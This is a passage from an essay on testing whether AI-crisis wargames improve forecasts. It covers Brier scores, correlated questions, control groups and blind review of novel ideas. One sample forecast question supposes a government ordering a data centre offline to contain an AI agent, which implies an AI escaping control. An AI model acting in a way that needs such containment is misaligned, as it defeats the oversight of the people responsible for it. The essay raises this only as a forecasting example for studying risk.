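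Players give a probability for each question before the game and again afterwards. When the answers are known, the organisers calculate a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a player thinks theft has a 20% chance before the game and a 50% chance afterwards. If the theft occurs, the score improves from (0.2 − 1)^2 = 0.64 to (0.5 − 1)^2 = 0.25. If it doesn't occur, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.25. Although the possible improvement is larger than the possible loss, raising the estimate improves the average score only if the real chance of theft is above 35%, halfway between the two estimates.

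One question is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose the player moves from 20% to 50% on five separate questions and that 20% was right all along. Two or more of the events would still have a 26% chance of happening, which would make the game seem to have improved the player's forecasts. With 20 questions, the chance of being misled falls to about 3%. This assumes that the questions are independent, but many questions about AI depend on how fast it improves. If progress suddenly speeds up, a dozen alarming forecasts may come true together, so 20 questions might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

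The organisers also need a randomly chosen comparison group that discusses the same briefing without playing. Both groups would answer the questions before the session, the next day and a month later.

Organisers can't score findings about crises that haven't happened, but they could ask about smaller events, such as whether, by the end of 2028, any government will order a data centre to disconnect to contain an AI agent. Questions that resolve within a year or two test only the first few turns of a game that runs into the 2030s, so a good score on them is weak evidence about the ending.

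Officials may not use a game's findings even when the foresight is good. Dougherty notes in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several pandemic games before COVID-19 anticipated both events and the government's difficulties, but didn't guide its response. If a finding is stated as the probability of an event by a given date, officials can at least compare it with other risks in their budget and know when to review it.

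### Measuring surprise

Many designers would object that accuracy is the wrong test. According to the Hoover Institution, the main value of games is in understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues write that designers "should strive for realism, not prediction". A game that reveals one overlooked danger may be worth running even if its players forecast poorly. Schelling's argument for games didn't depend on accurate forecasts either.

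This objection is right for innovation games but less convincing for games that claim to explain behaviour. Tecott replies that if researchers understand why people act as they do, they should be better able to say what people will probably do. Someone who claims that missing inspections cause treaties to fail is also predicting that treaties without inspections will fail more often.

Organisers who value games for the unexpected ideas they produce can measure those too. Before play, the participants and a few outside experts each list every risk and response they can think of, and the organisers seal the lists. The organisers then randomly assign some groups to play the game and others to discuss the same problem for the same length of time. Afterwards, they remove every idea already on the sealed lists and mix the rest together. Specialists judge whether each remaining idea is possible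 and whether it matters, without knowing whether it came from a game or a discussion.

This last step is necessary because an idea can be surprising and still be nonsense. Suppose the game groups produce 12 new ideas and the discussion groups produce eight, but the specialists think only three from the games and five from the discussions are worth pursuing. The discussions would then have been more useful. A year later, the organisers could also count how many of the ideas had changed a plan and how many had turned out to be wrong.

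Organisers can estimate how likely they are to hear a new concern. Suppose ten runs produce 60 mentions of concerns, and 12 concerns come up only once. By a standard statistical estimate, the next mention has a 12 in 60, or 20%, chance of being new, so another run is probably worthwhile. If only one concern had come up just once, the chance would be less than 2%, and the organisers would probably learn more by inviting different people or changing the scenario.
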